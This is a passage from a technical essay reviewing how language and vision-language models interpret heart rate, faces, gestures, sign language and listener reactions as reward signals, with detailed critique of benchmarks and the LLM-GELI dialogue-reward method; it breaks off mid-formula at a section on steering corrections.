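The older language model did best because other software did the measuring. That software had the advantage that its developers had trained parts of it on the study's other 34 participants. Newer language models may also write better analysis code. Still, errors as large as GPT-4o's would matter for a reward. If the errors in two estimates are independent, the error in their difference is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. That makes it about 21 beats for GPT-4o, which is more than Ben's jump of 16, and about 8 with the processing program. The true figures may be lower, because an error that stays the same throughout a recording would cancel out.

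The processing program also reconstructs up to 15 seconds of signal corrupted by movement, using the clean stretches on either side. This makes sense for a daily average but would be risky here, because a jolt from braking could corrupt the same seconds in which the pulse responds. The program would then fill them with plausible values based on calmer moments. A translation layer that used the program would need a record of which seconds were measured.

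Researchers can also train an encoder to turn stretches of signal into the vectors a language model uses internally, instead of writing the signal out as numbers. Han, Beyan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in medical time series analysis*, review many such designs for heart, brain and wearable-sensor data. They note that researchers often apply models built for text or images without accounting for distinctive features of physiological signals, such as complex timing and variation between patients. The open problems they list include hallucination and reasoning about time.

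### What a written answer leaves out

A model that views the person directly doesn't need descriptors, but it usually still has to write down what it found. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* measured the cost of this for faces. Eleven openly available models, among them Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, rated emotions in 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had also rated. The study scores agreement from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, with larger penalties for larger disagreements, and concentrates on the five emotions on which the experts agreed most:

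| Way of getting the rating | Agreement with an individual expert |
|---|---|
| Model writes a list of ratings | 0.425 |
| Model answers yes or no for each emotion, cut at a probability of 0.5 | 0.362 |
| The same question, using the probability of "yes" | 0.553 |
| A second expert | 0.468 |

The two rows for yes-or-no questions come from the same models, faces and questions. Their results differ (0.553 versus 0.362) only because the threshold discards how strongly each model leaned towards "yes". Asking for a written list sixteen times and averaging the answers didn't recover the difference. About half of the improvement over the written list came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from using a probability instead of the printed answer.

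*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* suggests a fairly simple way to improve translation layers, which is to ask the model a narrow question and keep the probability it gives. The evidence for real faces is weaker, though. On 2,052 photographs of posed expressions, the same change raised accuracy by only three percentage points on average, and two models got worse. That test had one correct answer per photograph and gave no credit for judging intensity, which had accounted for much of the gain on the portraits. The expert ratings also describe how a face looks to an observer, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't establish what the person felt.

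The loss need not come from the vocabulary itself. *Is Text All You Need?* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech system that turns each short stretch of sound into a weighted average of 16 word vectors, chosen from the 152,064 that the language model already uses for text. A single choice from that vocabulary can convey at most about 17 bits, while a set of 16 can convey up to about 231, so the mixture has room for tone of voice as well as words. The researchers kept the word vectors fixed and trained the selection step and part of the language model.

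The resulting system transcribed clearly read speech with a word error rate of 4.0% and identified the speaker's emotion in 84.3% of 2,063 test recordings. The choice of the 16 entries carried the emotional information, and their weights hardly mattered. Accuracy ranged from 94.7% on one collection of recordings to 64.6% on another. Hsu and colleagues divided each collection by recording, so the same speaker could appear in both training and test. Their result applies to mixtures of word vectors, which no one could read as a sentence. It suggests that emotion is lost when a system picks a single written word at each step, and that developers can train a language model to use a richer input.

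A written description can also leave out needed details when a program makes it before anyone knows what the question will be. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RAVEN* for robots that have to remember places. One kind of memory stored captions of what the robot's camera had recorded. Another stored the images as vectors, so the language model could retrieve the relevant pictures and look at them again. Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 61% of questions about 19 simulated buildings with the caption memory and between 86% and 87% with the image memory. On 21 questions about real buildings, the difference was smaller, 80% against about 90%.

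These questions were about objects and rooms, not people, but a similar problem arises if a system writes "passenger looks relaxed" and deletes the video, because the passenger's grip on the door handle may matter later. The advantage of keeping images also depended on the model. With the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B, the image memory did little better than captions on the real buildings.

### Naming a gesture and knowing what it means

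Gestures are a useful test of direct viewing because the person usually intends a particular message, so the ground truth is clearer than for a facial expression. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, filmed an actor making eight traffic gestures, including "reverse", "follow" and "hail", in front of a white wall. They tested three openly available models, VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2, on the clips without training them on such gestures.

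The models mostly received the clips in windows of eight frames, which last about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second, though the gestures could take several seconds. This matters for "reverse", in which the actor repeatedly pushed his palms towards the camera and drew them back. A licensed driver who described one such window thought it looked almost like a signal to stop or slow down, so windowing can mislead people too. But even when VideoLLaMA2 received the whole clip, it wrote that the pedestrian was making a stop gesture, and VideoLLaMA3 still wrote only that he was making a gesture with his hands.

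Bossen and colleagues evaluated the captions in three ways. First, they converted each caption and a reference description into vectors and measured how similar the two were. The averages for different models and prompts ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, while a rewording with the same meaning scored about 0.80 in their own check of the measure. However, captions by licensed drivers also averaged only 0.54, against 0.44 to 0.50 for the models. The measure barely separates good descriptions from bad ones, perhaps because descriptions with opposite meanings, such as "signals the driver to stop" and "signals the driver to reverse", can share most of their words.

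Choosing from a list of nine gestures gave a clearer result:

| Source of the answer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions by licensed drivers | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Qwen2 labelled 56 of the 62 windows "stop" and the other 6 "hail". If a third of the windows showed a stop gesture, a program that always output "stop" would get almost exactly the same scores. Qwen2's labels can carry at most 0.46 bits about the gesture, whereas identifying one of nine equally common gestures would require 3.2 bits. VideoLLaMA2 similarly output "hail" 53 times. VideoLLaMA3 recognised "stop" and "hail" fairly well but confused "reverse" with "stop", a mistake that could put a car and a pedestrian on a collision course.

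The third test measured how much of the movement a caption preserves. The researchers read captions of the "reverse" clip aloud to a person, who acted them out, and software compared the performer's body positions with those in the clip. The average squared error was about 300 for the reference caption, 400 for the VideoLLaMA captions and 600 for Qwen2's. Qwen2 tended to write longer captions and add details that were not in the clip, which may have misled the performer more than a very short caption would have.

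This is a clever way to measure what text retains, but so far it has been tried with only one clip and one performer, who was not the same height as the actor. Timing was also hard to reproduce from a caption. Even careful descriptions can be ambiguous. Some human annotators used "left" from the driver's point of view, and one gave both the driver's and the pedestrian's. A language model that later reads "he waves to the left" cannot check whose left was meant.

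A later paper on driver safety, *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026), describes the traffic results as pilot evidence, which seems right given that they came from eight clips and three small models. Bossen and colleagues didn't separate recognising a movement from understanding its purpose. In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) separated the two, using 600 photographs of six hand gestures, such as a raised palm or a thumbs-up. They combined each photograph with eight written scenarios, including a crane moving a load and a person alone in a care home, and asked five models to name the gesture and choose how a safety system should respond.

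An August 2024 version of GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response in only 53.3% of cases. A rule that ignored the photograph and always picked the most common response for the scenario would have scored 58.3%, though GPT-4o beat that rule on a measure that gives equal weight to rare and common responses. When the researchers supplied the correct gesture in words, no model improved by more than 3.2 percentage points, so recognising the gesture wasn't the main difficulty. The researchers chose the correct responses by discussing 48 combinations of gesture and scenario among themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. The gap still suggests that an accurate descriptor such as "raised palm" can lead a translation layer to the wrong reward.

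The models also rarely used the option of being unsure. In a quarter of the 4,800 cases, the correct response was to treat the gesture as ambiguous and check. Qwen2.5-VL chose this 16 times, and LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2 and Phi-3.5-Vision never did. GPT-4o chose it 1,276 times, close to the correct 1,200, so not all language models underuse the option. But a developer can't assume that a model will use an "unclear" label just because it is available.

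### Help from the surroundings

People often use the surroundings to tell what a movement means. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how much models depend on those surroundings. The researchers recorded 86 mimed actions with motion capture and transferred them to an animated figure. For example, the figure mimes shooting a basketball, and an observer has to identify the action from the movement alone. The researchers could then change the background without changing the movement.

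They tested six models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Phi 3.5, InternVL2.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the best on a blank background. The table gives its accuracy and that of human participants, in percent:

| Background | Gemini, four choices | Gemini, own words | People, four choices | People, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 52.3 | 19.8 | 99.6 | 89.5 |
| Fits the action | 68.6 | 51.2 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
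| Misleading | 37.2 | 12.8 | 99.2 | 93.4 |

The background hardly affected people, but a fitting one, such as a basketball court, more than doubled the model's score when it had to answer in its own words. When the background was a concert hall, the model mistook climbing for conducting an orchestra. Giving the model a list of choices helped in much the same way as a fitting background. In a translation layer, the model usually has to describe what it sees without being given the right answer among four options, so the lower scores are more relevant.

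Cho and colleagues also had Gemini describe the movement before interpreting it. On a blank background, the description was partly wrong in 54% of cases and completely wrong in 16%. In another 13%, the description was right but the interpretation was wrong. GPT-4o had nearly the opposite difficulty with hand gestures, which it could name but not interpret. The most likely reason is that the hand gestures were still photographs of familiar shapes, while understanding a mime requires following the body's movement over time. Three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o Mini's multiple-choice score from 41.9% to 74.4%, but its score when answering in its own words stayed around 10%.

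Accompanying words can have an even stronger effect than a background. For *EmoSign*, Chua, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 short clips of American Sign Language and had three Deaf native signers rate the emotion in them. They asked four models whether each clip was positive, neutral or negative, first with the video alone and then with an English caption of what the person had signed. With captions, GPT-4o's weighted F1 rose from 24% to 77%, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 16% to 54%. AffectGPT, a model specially trained on emotions, called every clip neutral without captions but reached 64% with them. MiniGPT4 was the only model that did worse with captions, and its score fell only slightly.

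The selection of clips probably exaggerates this effect. Most signed sentences were emotionally neutral, so the researchers used a program to find the ones whose captions had the most positive and most negative wording. Someone who read only those captions could presumably have guessed many of the ratings. A score for captions alone would show how much the signers' faces and hands added.

The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Some of the cues they mentioned, such as a thumbs-up, were in the video, but the researchers repeatedly had the impression that the models were building explanations to match the caption's sentiment instead of recognising emotion from the visual cues. If a pipeline also provides the transcript of a conversation, the reward may therefore depend mainly on what people said, even when the written reason mentions a face.

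### Neutral answers and stock phrases

AffectGPT's answers are an extreme case of a common distortion. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 11,072 photographs of faces from four established collections. The models chose from a list of seven or eight expressions, so guessing would be right about 13% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most accurate at 61.6%. GPT-4o (22.9%) and GPT-5 (23.2%) did worse than much smaller open models, largely because they answered "neutral" for most of the photographs.

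Zhang and colleagues attribute this to blurry pictures, from which the two OpenAI models couldn't extract enough detail. That may not be the whole explanation, since other models coped with the same pictures. Chua and colleagues propose another possible cause, that training models to be helpful and harmless may discourage firm statements about a person's feelings. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and Chua and colleagues say theirs needs more research.

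The direction of the drift also changes with the task. GPT-4o called most photographed faces neutral, but it leaned towards positive ratings for sign-language videos and rarely chose "neutral" even when it had captions. If a reward system converts "neutral" into zero, the passenger's displeasure disappears from training, whereas if it scores displeasure as mildly positive, training makes the unwelcome manoeuvre more frequent.

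Some emotions are also much harder for the models than others. More than half of the 20 models scored above 80% on happiness, but most scored below 10% on contempt, and many did badly on fear and disgust. A model with an overall accuracy of 60% can therefore still miss most of the reactions that should lower a reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that happiness is common in the training data. A plain smile is also probably easier to recognise than a slightly raised lip.

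Stock phrases make such errors harder to notice. In the sign-language study, GPT-4o repeatedly wrote "relaxed body language", and AffectGPT wrote "neutral expression" and remarked on the lack of obvious cues. These phrases fit almost any clip, so they carry little information about a particular one, as with the answer "stop" for nearly every traffic gesture. A reader who sees one critique at a time has no reason to suspect this, but the repetition becomes visible when the critiques of many different reactions are compared.

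Extra training can improve a model's accuracy without stopping it from citing facial features that aren't there. Zhang and colleagues used their results to build a specialised model, UniFER-7B, which outperformed the general-purpose models they compared it with. To create its training examples, they gave Gemini-2.5-Flash a face, the correct label and some rules about typical expressions, such as a frown and wide-open eyes for anger, and had it write reasoning that led to that label. After filtering, they had 229,394 explanations. A model trained on them may well name the right emotion more often, but it also learns to justify "anger" with features typical of anger, whether or not the face shows them.

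A caption can also describe something that isn't there, which is called an *emotion hallucination*. In a preliminary trial by Bossen and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o described a little girl as raising an arm and waving or pointing, although she was walking with both arms at her sides.

### One label for different people

Most of these tests have one correct label per face or clip, which leaves little room for variation between people, and that variation can be large. For one of the generated portraits, the four experts rated relief at 7, 0, 0 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 7, so any single number a language model gives will differ from at least two of their ratings. Across all 40 emotions, agreement between two experts was only 0.20.

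Sign language provides a clearer example because facial expressions are part of its grammar. In American Sign Language, raised eyebrows mark a yes-or-no question, and puffed cheeks can indicate intensity. One of the EmoSign researchers, who can hear and is not fluent in the language, rated the clips without captions and tended to see neutral clips as negative and positive ones as neutral. The models leaned the other way, towards neutral and positive ratings, so a developer can't correct for their errors by assuming they match those of someone who isn't fluent.

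A general-purpose model might do better if the prompt explained these conventions, but the benchmarks mostly test models without such help. Traffic gestures also differ between countries, as Bossen and colleagues note, and their actor didn't follow any official set. Cho and colleagues chose mimes that people interpret in the same way, so their results don't cover the gestures a car or robot would meet that people interpret differently.

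### Results from late 2026

The 2025 scores say little about the current limit, because newer models do considerably better on some of these tasks. The most informative recent test is by Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*. They collected 1,208 clips of young children with parents, teachers or other children, each about 12 seconds long. Annotators worked without sound, so their labels depend on what is visible. The questions range from the setting to what a child did at a particular moment and how another person responded. On the publicly available clips, the scores in percent were:

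| Questions about | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting, activity and child's age | 82.1 | 88.5 | 82.6 |
| Gaze and actions | 92.4 | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| Reactions, their causes and consequences | 86.5 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| All | 87.5 | 76.0 | 73.4 |

These models matched or outperformed people on questions about the setting but fell well behind on questions about behaviour. The gap was largest for questions about how someone responded to an action. People answered 94% of those correctly, and none of the 17 models reached 60%. A translation layer has to do something similar when it links a frown to the lane change before it. The models also tended to miss brief actions, which is a particular problem for reactions that last a second or less.

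The models' own descriptions were less complete than one would expect from their multiple-choice scores. GPT-5 mini's free descriptions included 43.8% of the interactions that the annotators had recorded, and no other model's included more than 22%. A critique based on such a description would miss more than half of what happened between the two people. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 69.7% overall, are small models in their families, so the strongest models may well do better. Huynh and colleagues studied children and the people around them, and adults reacting to a machine could be easier or harder to read.

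There are signs of progress on traffic gestures outside the benchmarks. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that, according to an independent review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, some commercial robotaxis now respond to gestures by traffic police. Those are complete driving systems, so this doesn't establish that a general-purpose model could describe the same gestures. The paper still describes vision-language models as unreliable for moving gestures, but it bases this on earlier research.

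Developers can also combine the two routes. *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers robots that have to understand an instruction such as "pick that up" from someone who is pointing. The system draws the hand's skeleton and a ray from the fingertip onto the camera image, and separately adds a written description of the gesture and the task. The ray preserves the exact direction, which is hard to put into words, and the robot's control model still receives the image if the description is wrong.

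## Rewarding a conversation model from a listener's reactions

In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, a language model reads written descriptions of how a listener behaved and scores each thing the other person said. The researchers then trained a dialogue model on those scores and had people judge its replies, so their work covers every step from reaction to policy. Their method, LLM-GELI, replaces the hand-written rule in an earlier method, GELI ("global explicit, local implicit" feedback). The explicit part is one rating of the whole conversation, and the implicit part is the listener's reactions along the way.

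Both methods use recordings from *The CANDOR corpus*, for which Reece, Cooney and colleagues (2023) paired strangers over video chat during 2020 and told them to talk about whatever they liked for at least 25 minutes. It holds 1,656 conversations, which last 31 minutes on average. The rating comes from a survey question that asked each person afterwards how positive or negative they had felt overall. About 77% of the ratings were 70 or higher out of 100, and only 2% were below 50.

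A rating of 80 for a half-hour conversation doesn't show which remarks the listener enjoyed. RLHF needs a score for each reply, so the listener's reactions are supposed to guide how the rating is divided among the replies.

### From one rating to a score for every turn

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, introduced GELI with a very simple rule for reactions. Software classifies the listener's facial expression, and the rule gives the speaker's turn a 1 if the listener looks happy and a 0 otherwise. A reward model $r_\theta$ that reads only the transcript then learns to minimise

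$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R-\textstyle\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_t-r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the listener's rating, $s_t$ the conversation so far, $a_t$ what the speaker says next, and $f_t$ the 1 or 0 from the listener's face. The first term pushes the scores to add up to the rating, the second pulls each score towards $f_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Anyone can check the rule that sets $f_t$, but it is crude because it treats a polite smile the same as a laugh, and a look of disgust the same as a blank face.

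LLM-GELI gives the interpretation to a language model instead:

1. Software measures 16 things about the listener: four properties of the voice, whether the person is looking at the screen, two kinds of nod, a smile, and the probabilities of eight facial expressions. It averages each one over an utterance and attaches the result to the transcript in words. The researchers count the words spoken as a seventeenth feature.
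2. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the transcript, the descriptors and the final rating. The prompt tells it to divide the rating among the speaker's turns, with positive, negative or zero scores that add up to the total.
3. A smaller language model, BART, learns to predict these scores from the text alone. This is the reward model. The researchers used 360 conversations to train it and 40 to test it.
4. Llama-2, the dialogue model, trains to write replies that the reward model scores highly, using the openings of 600 other conversations. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, as in the proposal by Sun and colleagues.

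The researchers also ran the whole process without the descriptors of the listener's behaviour, giving o3-mini only the transcript and the rating. The difference between the two versions is the best available evidence of what the reactions contributed.

A turn lasts about 12 seconds, so a one-second wince makes up only about a twelfth of the turn's average. The four voice measurements provide little information about a silent listener.

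Dividing a fixed total also introduces an error, because the average reward per turn falls as the number of turns rises. Suppose two listeners both rate their conversation 80, but one speaker took 40 turns and the other took 160. The first speaker's turns earn 2 points on average and the second's earn 0.5. The same joke could receive four times as much reward in the conversation with fewer turns.

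The listeners reacted to human speakers. The reward model has to generalize from those reactions to the dialogue model's replies, which no listener heard at any point in training.

### What the crowd workers chose

The researchers evaluated the trained models with 300 crowd workers, who read part of a conversation and a set of possible replies, then ticked every reply that fitted a description, such as making the user feel positive. The table gives the percentage of cases in which workers ticked each model's reply. CANDOR is the corpus used in training, while SODA consists of short dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote.

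| Quality of the reply | CANDOR: original Llama-2 | CANDOR: transcript only | CANDOR: with reactions | SODA: original Llama-2 | SODA: transcript only | SODA: with reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional connection | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| Positivity | 22.0 | 25.3 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Social understanding | 23.7 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Wanting to talk to it | 19.0 | 25.3 | 24.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
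| Interest | 8.7 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Wanting to use it again | 16.3 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Specific | 86.3 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Sensible | 94.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Fluent | 92.3 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.3 |

Training on o3-mini's scores clearly changed the dialogue model on CANDOR, but most of the improvement appeared even when the scores were based on the transcript alone. Adding the listeners' reactions raised seven of the nine measures by between 0.3 and 3.7 points and lowered the other two, including positivity, the quality closest to what the listeners had rated. Of the two versions, only the transcript-only one differed significantly from the original Llama-2 on positivity.

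The reactions made a larger difference on SODA, at least in proportion. Interest rose from 1.7% to 5.7%, and all the other social measures rose too. Part of the contrast arises because the transcript-only version did worse than the original Llama-2 on four of these measures. It is slightly odd that the clearest benefit appeared on written dialogues between invented characters, which never had a listener to react. This may be because the reactions led o3-mini to reward habits of speech that also work well elsewhere.

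Each percentage seems to be based on about 300 judgements, so a figure near 25% has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The two-point drop in positivity is well within that noise, as are most of the gains on CANDOR. The rise in interest on SODA is harder to attribute to sampling error. But the researchers trained each version only once, because they lacked computing power, and the margins they report reflect variation across three parts of the test set. Another training run on the same data might have changed the order of the two versions. The significance tests compare each version only with the original Llama-2, not with the other version.

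They also tested the models on conversations in which one person gives another emotional support. The version that used reactions scored 36.0% on positivity, compared with 35.0% for the transcript-only version and 17.0% for the original Llama-2. Workers wanted to use it again in 39.9% of cases, compared with 31.1% for the transcript-only version. But they found only 77.0% of its replies sensible, compared with 83.0% for the transcript-only version and 92.0% for the original. A listener's good mood is an incomplete target when the listener needs support, and a model that optimises for it may lose qualities that mood doesn't reflect.

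On CANDOR, GELI, which uses the hand-written rule, scored highest of any method for emotional connection (27.0%), positivity (25.7%) and wanting to use the model again (23.3%), though its replies were less fluent and less sensible. These results support the claim that o3-mini can save developers the work of designing a rule, but they don't establish that it interprets reactions better than the rule does.

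In the original GELI experiments, facial reactions seemed to matter much more. Lee and colleagues' model trained on both ratings and faces scored 44.3% for positivity, compared with 16.3% for their model trained on ratings alone. However, the ratings-only model was a weak baseline. Sample replies from this kind of model in the later paper include "\*blinks nervously\* Totally cool", which suggests that training had damaged its basic ability to hold a conversation.

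A more general problem is that the crowd workers read the conversations without taking part in them. They chose the human speaker's actual reply as likely to please in only 7.7% of CANDOR cases, less often than they chose the original Llama-2's. The human replies were often just "All right" or "Mhm", which look dull in print, but most of the people who heard such replies rated their conversations 70 or higher. Transcript readers and participants evidently have quite different preferences, and only the participants' preferences could confirm that the reactions were translated correctly.

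### Two automatic measures

The researchers also evaluated the reward models directly, using two measures that Lee and colleagues introduced. *Global loss* is the average squared difference between the listener's rating of a conversation and the sum of its turn scores. *Local difference* is the average score of turns after which the listener looked happy, minus the average score of the other turns.

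| Basis of the scores | Global loss | Local difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | not applicable | 0.087 |
| Average rating, the same for every conversation | 245.5 | 0.000 |
| Ratings only, best older method | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| Facial expression only | 1,546.2 | 0.256 |
| GELI | 176.9 | 0.063 |
| LLM-GELI, transcript only | 25.0 | −0.001 |
| LLM-GELI, with reactions | 24.3 | 0.012 |

Global loss can't show whether o3-mini used the listener's reactions, because the prompt states the total rating and o3-mini can match it without them. If a listener gives a rating of 80 and the speaker took four turns, scores of 20, 20, 20 and 20 have the right sum, but so do 80, 0, 0 and 0, or 100, −20, 0 and 0. The typical error, calculated as the square root of the loss, was nearly the same with reactions (4.9 points) as without (5.0).

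The measure is also biased against scores based only on faces. The software classified 40% of expressions as happy, and a speaker took about 80 turns on average. Scoring happy turns as 1 and all others as 0 would therefore give a total of about 32, far below a typical rating. The loss would be very large even if the listener had enjoyed every turn that drew a smile.

The low losses for LLM-GELI are also surprising because the reward model never receives the rating and has to estimate each turn from text. Over 80 turns, a consistent error of only 0.06 points per turn would add up to about 5 points, which is as large as its typical error. If the ratings in the test set varied as much as the first rows of the table imply, the reward model would explain about 90% of their variation.

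That would be a remarkable result given other findings from the same corpus. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compared standard lists of positive and negative words with several other measures. The word lists were related to people's reports of their own feelings in two other datasets, but not consistently in CANDOR. BART can detect much more in a transcript than a word list can, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, an error of 5 points would be easier to understand if it described o3-mini's own scores, since o3-mini was given the total to match, but the researchers define the measure on the reward model's predictions.

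The comparison's figures for older methods were probably carried over from the paper by Lee and colleagues, since they all match it to the last digit. Lee and colleagues tested on 50 conversations and the LLM-GELI researchers on 40, so some of the drop from 172 to 24 could reflect a different set of conversations.

Local difference is more informative because it depends on which turns get the points. It was −0.001 without reactions, so those scores had no connection with happy faces. With reactions it was 0.012, which is in the expected direction but hard to interpret because of the scales.

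The row for human readers measures how well people can predict a listener's facial reaction from text. It is not an upper limit or a measure of how well people read faces. Lee and colleagues explain that annotators saw only the written conversation and the speaker's next remark, then guessed whether the remark would give the listener a positive feeling. The value of 0.087 means that annotators said yes 8.7 percentage points more often when the listener had looked happy. If the listener had looked happy in half the turns, annotators would have been right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

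The 0.256 figure is on a similar scale, since the model behind it was trained on ones and zeros. LLM-GELI's scores are in rating points, and multiplying them by ten would raise the local difference from 0.012 to 0.12 without changing which turns scored higher. It would not affect the dialogue model's training either, because the researchers normalised the scores first. A fair comparison would divide the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. Lee and colleagues give a variance of 0.0778 for GELI, which makes its difference about 0.23 standard deviations. LLM-GELI has no published variance. If its standard deviation were 0.05, its difference would be about as large as GELI's, and if it were 1, the difference would be negligible. A standard deviation of 1 seems more likely to me, since an average turn gets about one point and o3-mini is prompted to pick out the important turns.

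A large local difference isn't always desirable. It shows that scores are higher when the listener looks happy, but strangers on a video call also smile out of politeness. A reward model that only counted smiles would do very well on this measure.

### Two places where reactions can disappear

Writing the descriptors loses some information, as it did with Ben's pulse. The researchers acknowledge that it "may obscure or distort" ambiguous or conflicting cues. They add that the scores can be only as reliable as the detectors, some of which are quite basic. The gaze detector, for instance, works by counting white pixels.

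More is lost when the reward model learns from o3-mini's scores, because it never receives the descriptors. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average score for a given text:

$$r_\theta^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{\text{LLM}}\mid s,a\,\big].$$

Suppose ten listeners hear the same question at the same point in similar conversations. o3-mini gives the question 1 point for each of the seven who look pleased and −2 for each of the three who look hurt. The reward model learns the average, 0.1, and applies it to everyone. Even if o3-mini read all ten faces perfectly, the learned reward doesn't distinguish the three people who minded from the other seven.

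Some averaging over listeners' reactions is unavoidable. The dialogue model chooses its words before anyone reacts, and no listener is present during training, so a reward model that required the next reaction as input couldn't score a new reply. An average is also a reasonable guide to what to say to a stranger. But the reward model could have received the listener's earlier reactions, which are available before the reply. A person who has looked uncomfortable for two minutes may need a different reply from one who has been laughing, even if the transcripts are the same.

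The model trained only on facial expressions gives some idea of how much can pass through text. It in effect predicts the probability $p$ of a happy face from the transcript. Let $Y$ be 1 when the face is happy and 0 otherwise. If the predictions are well calibrated, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p\mid Y=1]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid Y=0]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

The left side is the local difference, and the right side is the share of the variation in happy faces that the transcript explains. On that assumption, a value of 0.256 means that the transcript explains about a quarter of the variation. The other three quarters include mistakes by the facial software, which would be no loss, and whatever depends on the particular listener. This is compatible with Munin and colleagues' finding that, in whole conversations, the positivity of people's words was related to their facial expressions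 but not consistently to their voices.

The small difference of 0.012 was measured after both steps, so the published figures can't show which one was responsible. Telling them apart requires the local difference for o3-mini's own scores, divided by their standard deviation. If those scores follow the listener's face closely, the reactions reached o3-mini and were lost when BART learned from text. If they hardly follow it, the loss came earlier, either in the descriptors or in how o3-mini used them, and giving o3-mini second-by-second descriptors for the same conversations would help determine which. Neither test requires new recordings.

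A second check would be to train another reward model on the same scores, with the descriptors as an additional input. If it predicted o3-mini's scores on held-out conversations much better than the text-only model did, the improvement would directly estimate what the text-only model discards.

### "Have you finished college?"

The researchers illustrate the value of reactions with one moment from a CANDOR conversation, when a speaker asks, "So um are you done with school? have you finished college?" GELI and the transcript-only version give the question a neutral or slightly positive score, which makes sense because it shows interest. The version that includes reactions gives it a clearly negative score. The researchers attribute this to cues "such as facial expression, vocal hesitancy, or disengaged affect", which may signal discomfort.

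This reading is plausible, since a question about college can embarrass someone who dropped out. A transcript would miss that kind of reaction. But the explanation lists kinds of cues that might have been present, without identifying which descriptor changed or by how much. Nobody asked the listener about this moment, and the survey at the end of the conversation had no question about it.

Other explanations fit the same negative score. The listener might have looked away to think about the answer, or might still have been reacting to the previous topic. The facial software could have misread the listener's expression while they were speaking. The score might also have been different on another attempt. When the researchers ran the same 10 conversations through a language model twice, the labels agreed for 89.1% of turns, with each turn placed in one of three categories (positive, neutral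 or negative combined, and unscored).

The researchers treat this agreement as support for the reliability of the scores. It suggests that the scores aren't arbitrary, but a model can repeat the same mistake, and agreement is easy to reach if most turns fall into one category. The test also ignores the size of the scores. It would be more useful to compare the scores with reactions to those without. If they also agreed about 89% of the time, the reactions would have changed no more labels than repeating the request does.

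Two of the limitations they list apply directly to this example. Small changes in the prompt's wording can change the scores considerably, and o3-mini's social knowledge comes from training data that may leave out how people behave in particular cultures or settings. A question about education is ordinary small talk in some places but may seem intrusive in others. Lee and colleagues had already called the relationship between momentary reactions and the final rating "understudied", and replacing their rule with a language model doesn't establish what that relationship is.

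Researchers can collect the missing ground truth by asking people how they felt. Another dataset that Munin and colleagues analysed contains videos of 49 people telling stories about good and bad events in their lives. The speakers then watched their videos and rated how they had felt at every half second. Similar ratings from CANDOR's listeners would have shown whether this listener minded the question about college, although people may misremember a feeling or be reluctant to admit it.

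## Inferring reward from a driver's corrections

A turn of the steering wheel has a clear direction, but it can still have several meanings. Suppose a car is about to pass close to a traffic cone and its driver steers left. The car rates paths on features scaled from 0 to 1, where higher is better. With invented figures, the turn changes three of them:

| Feature | Change after the turn |
|---|---|
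| Distance from the cone | +0.20 |
| Position in the lane | −0.15 |
| Distance from a puddle | −0.10 |

The driver may have cared only about the cone and put up with the other two changes. A program that learns from the turn alone would also infer that she likes driving off-centre and close to puddles.

*QuickLAP* uses a language model to work out which of these changes the driver intended. The driver speaks while steering, for example "Stay away from the cones!", so the feedback isn't entirely wordless, but the model still has to decide what a physical reaction was about. *QuickLAP* also gives an explicit formula for how this interpretation enters the reward, which Sun and colleagues left open.

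### From a correction to a change in weights

The reward is a weighted sum. For a path $\xi$,

$$R_\theta(\xi)=\theta^\top\Phi(\xi),$$

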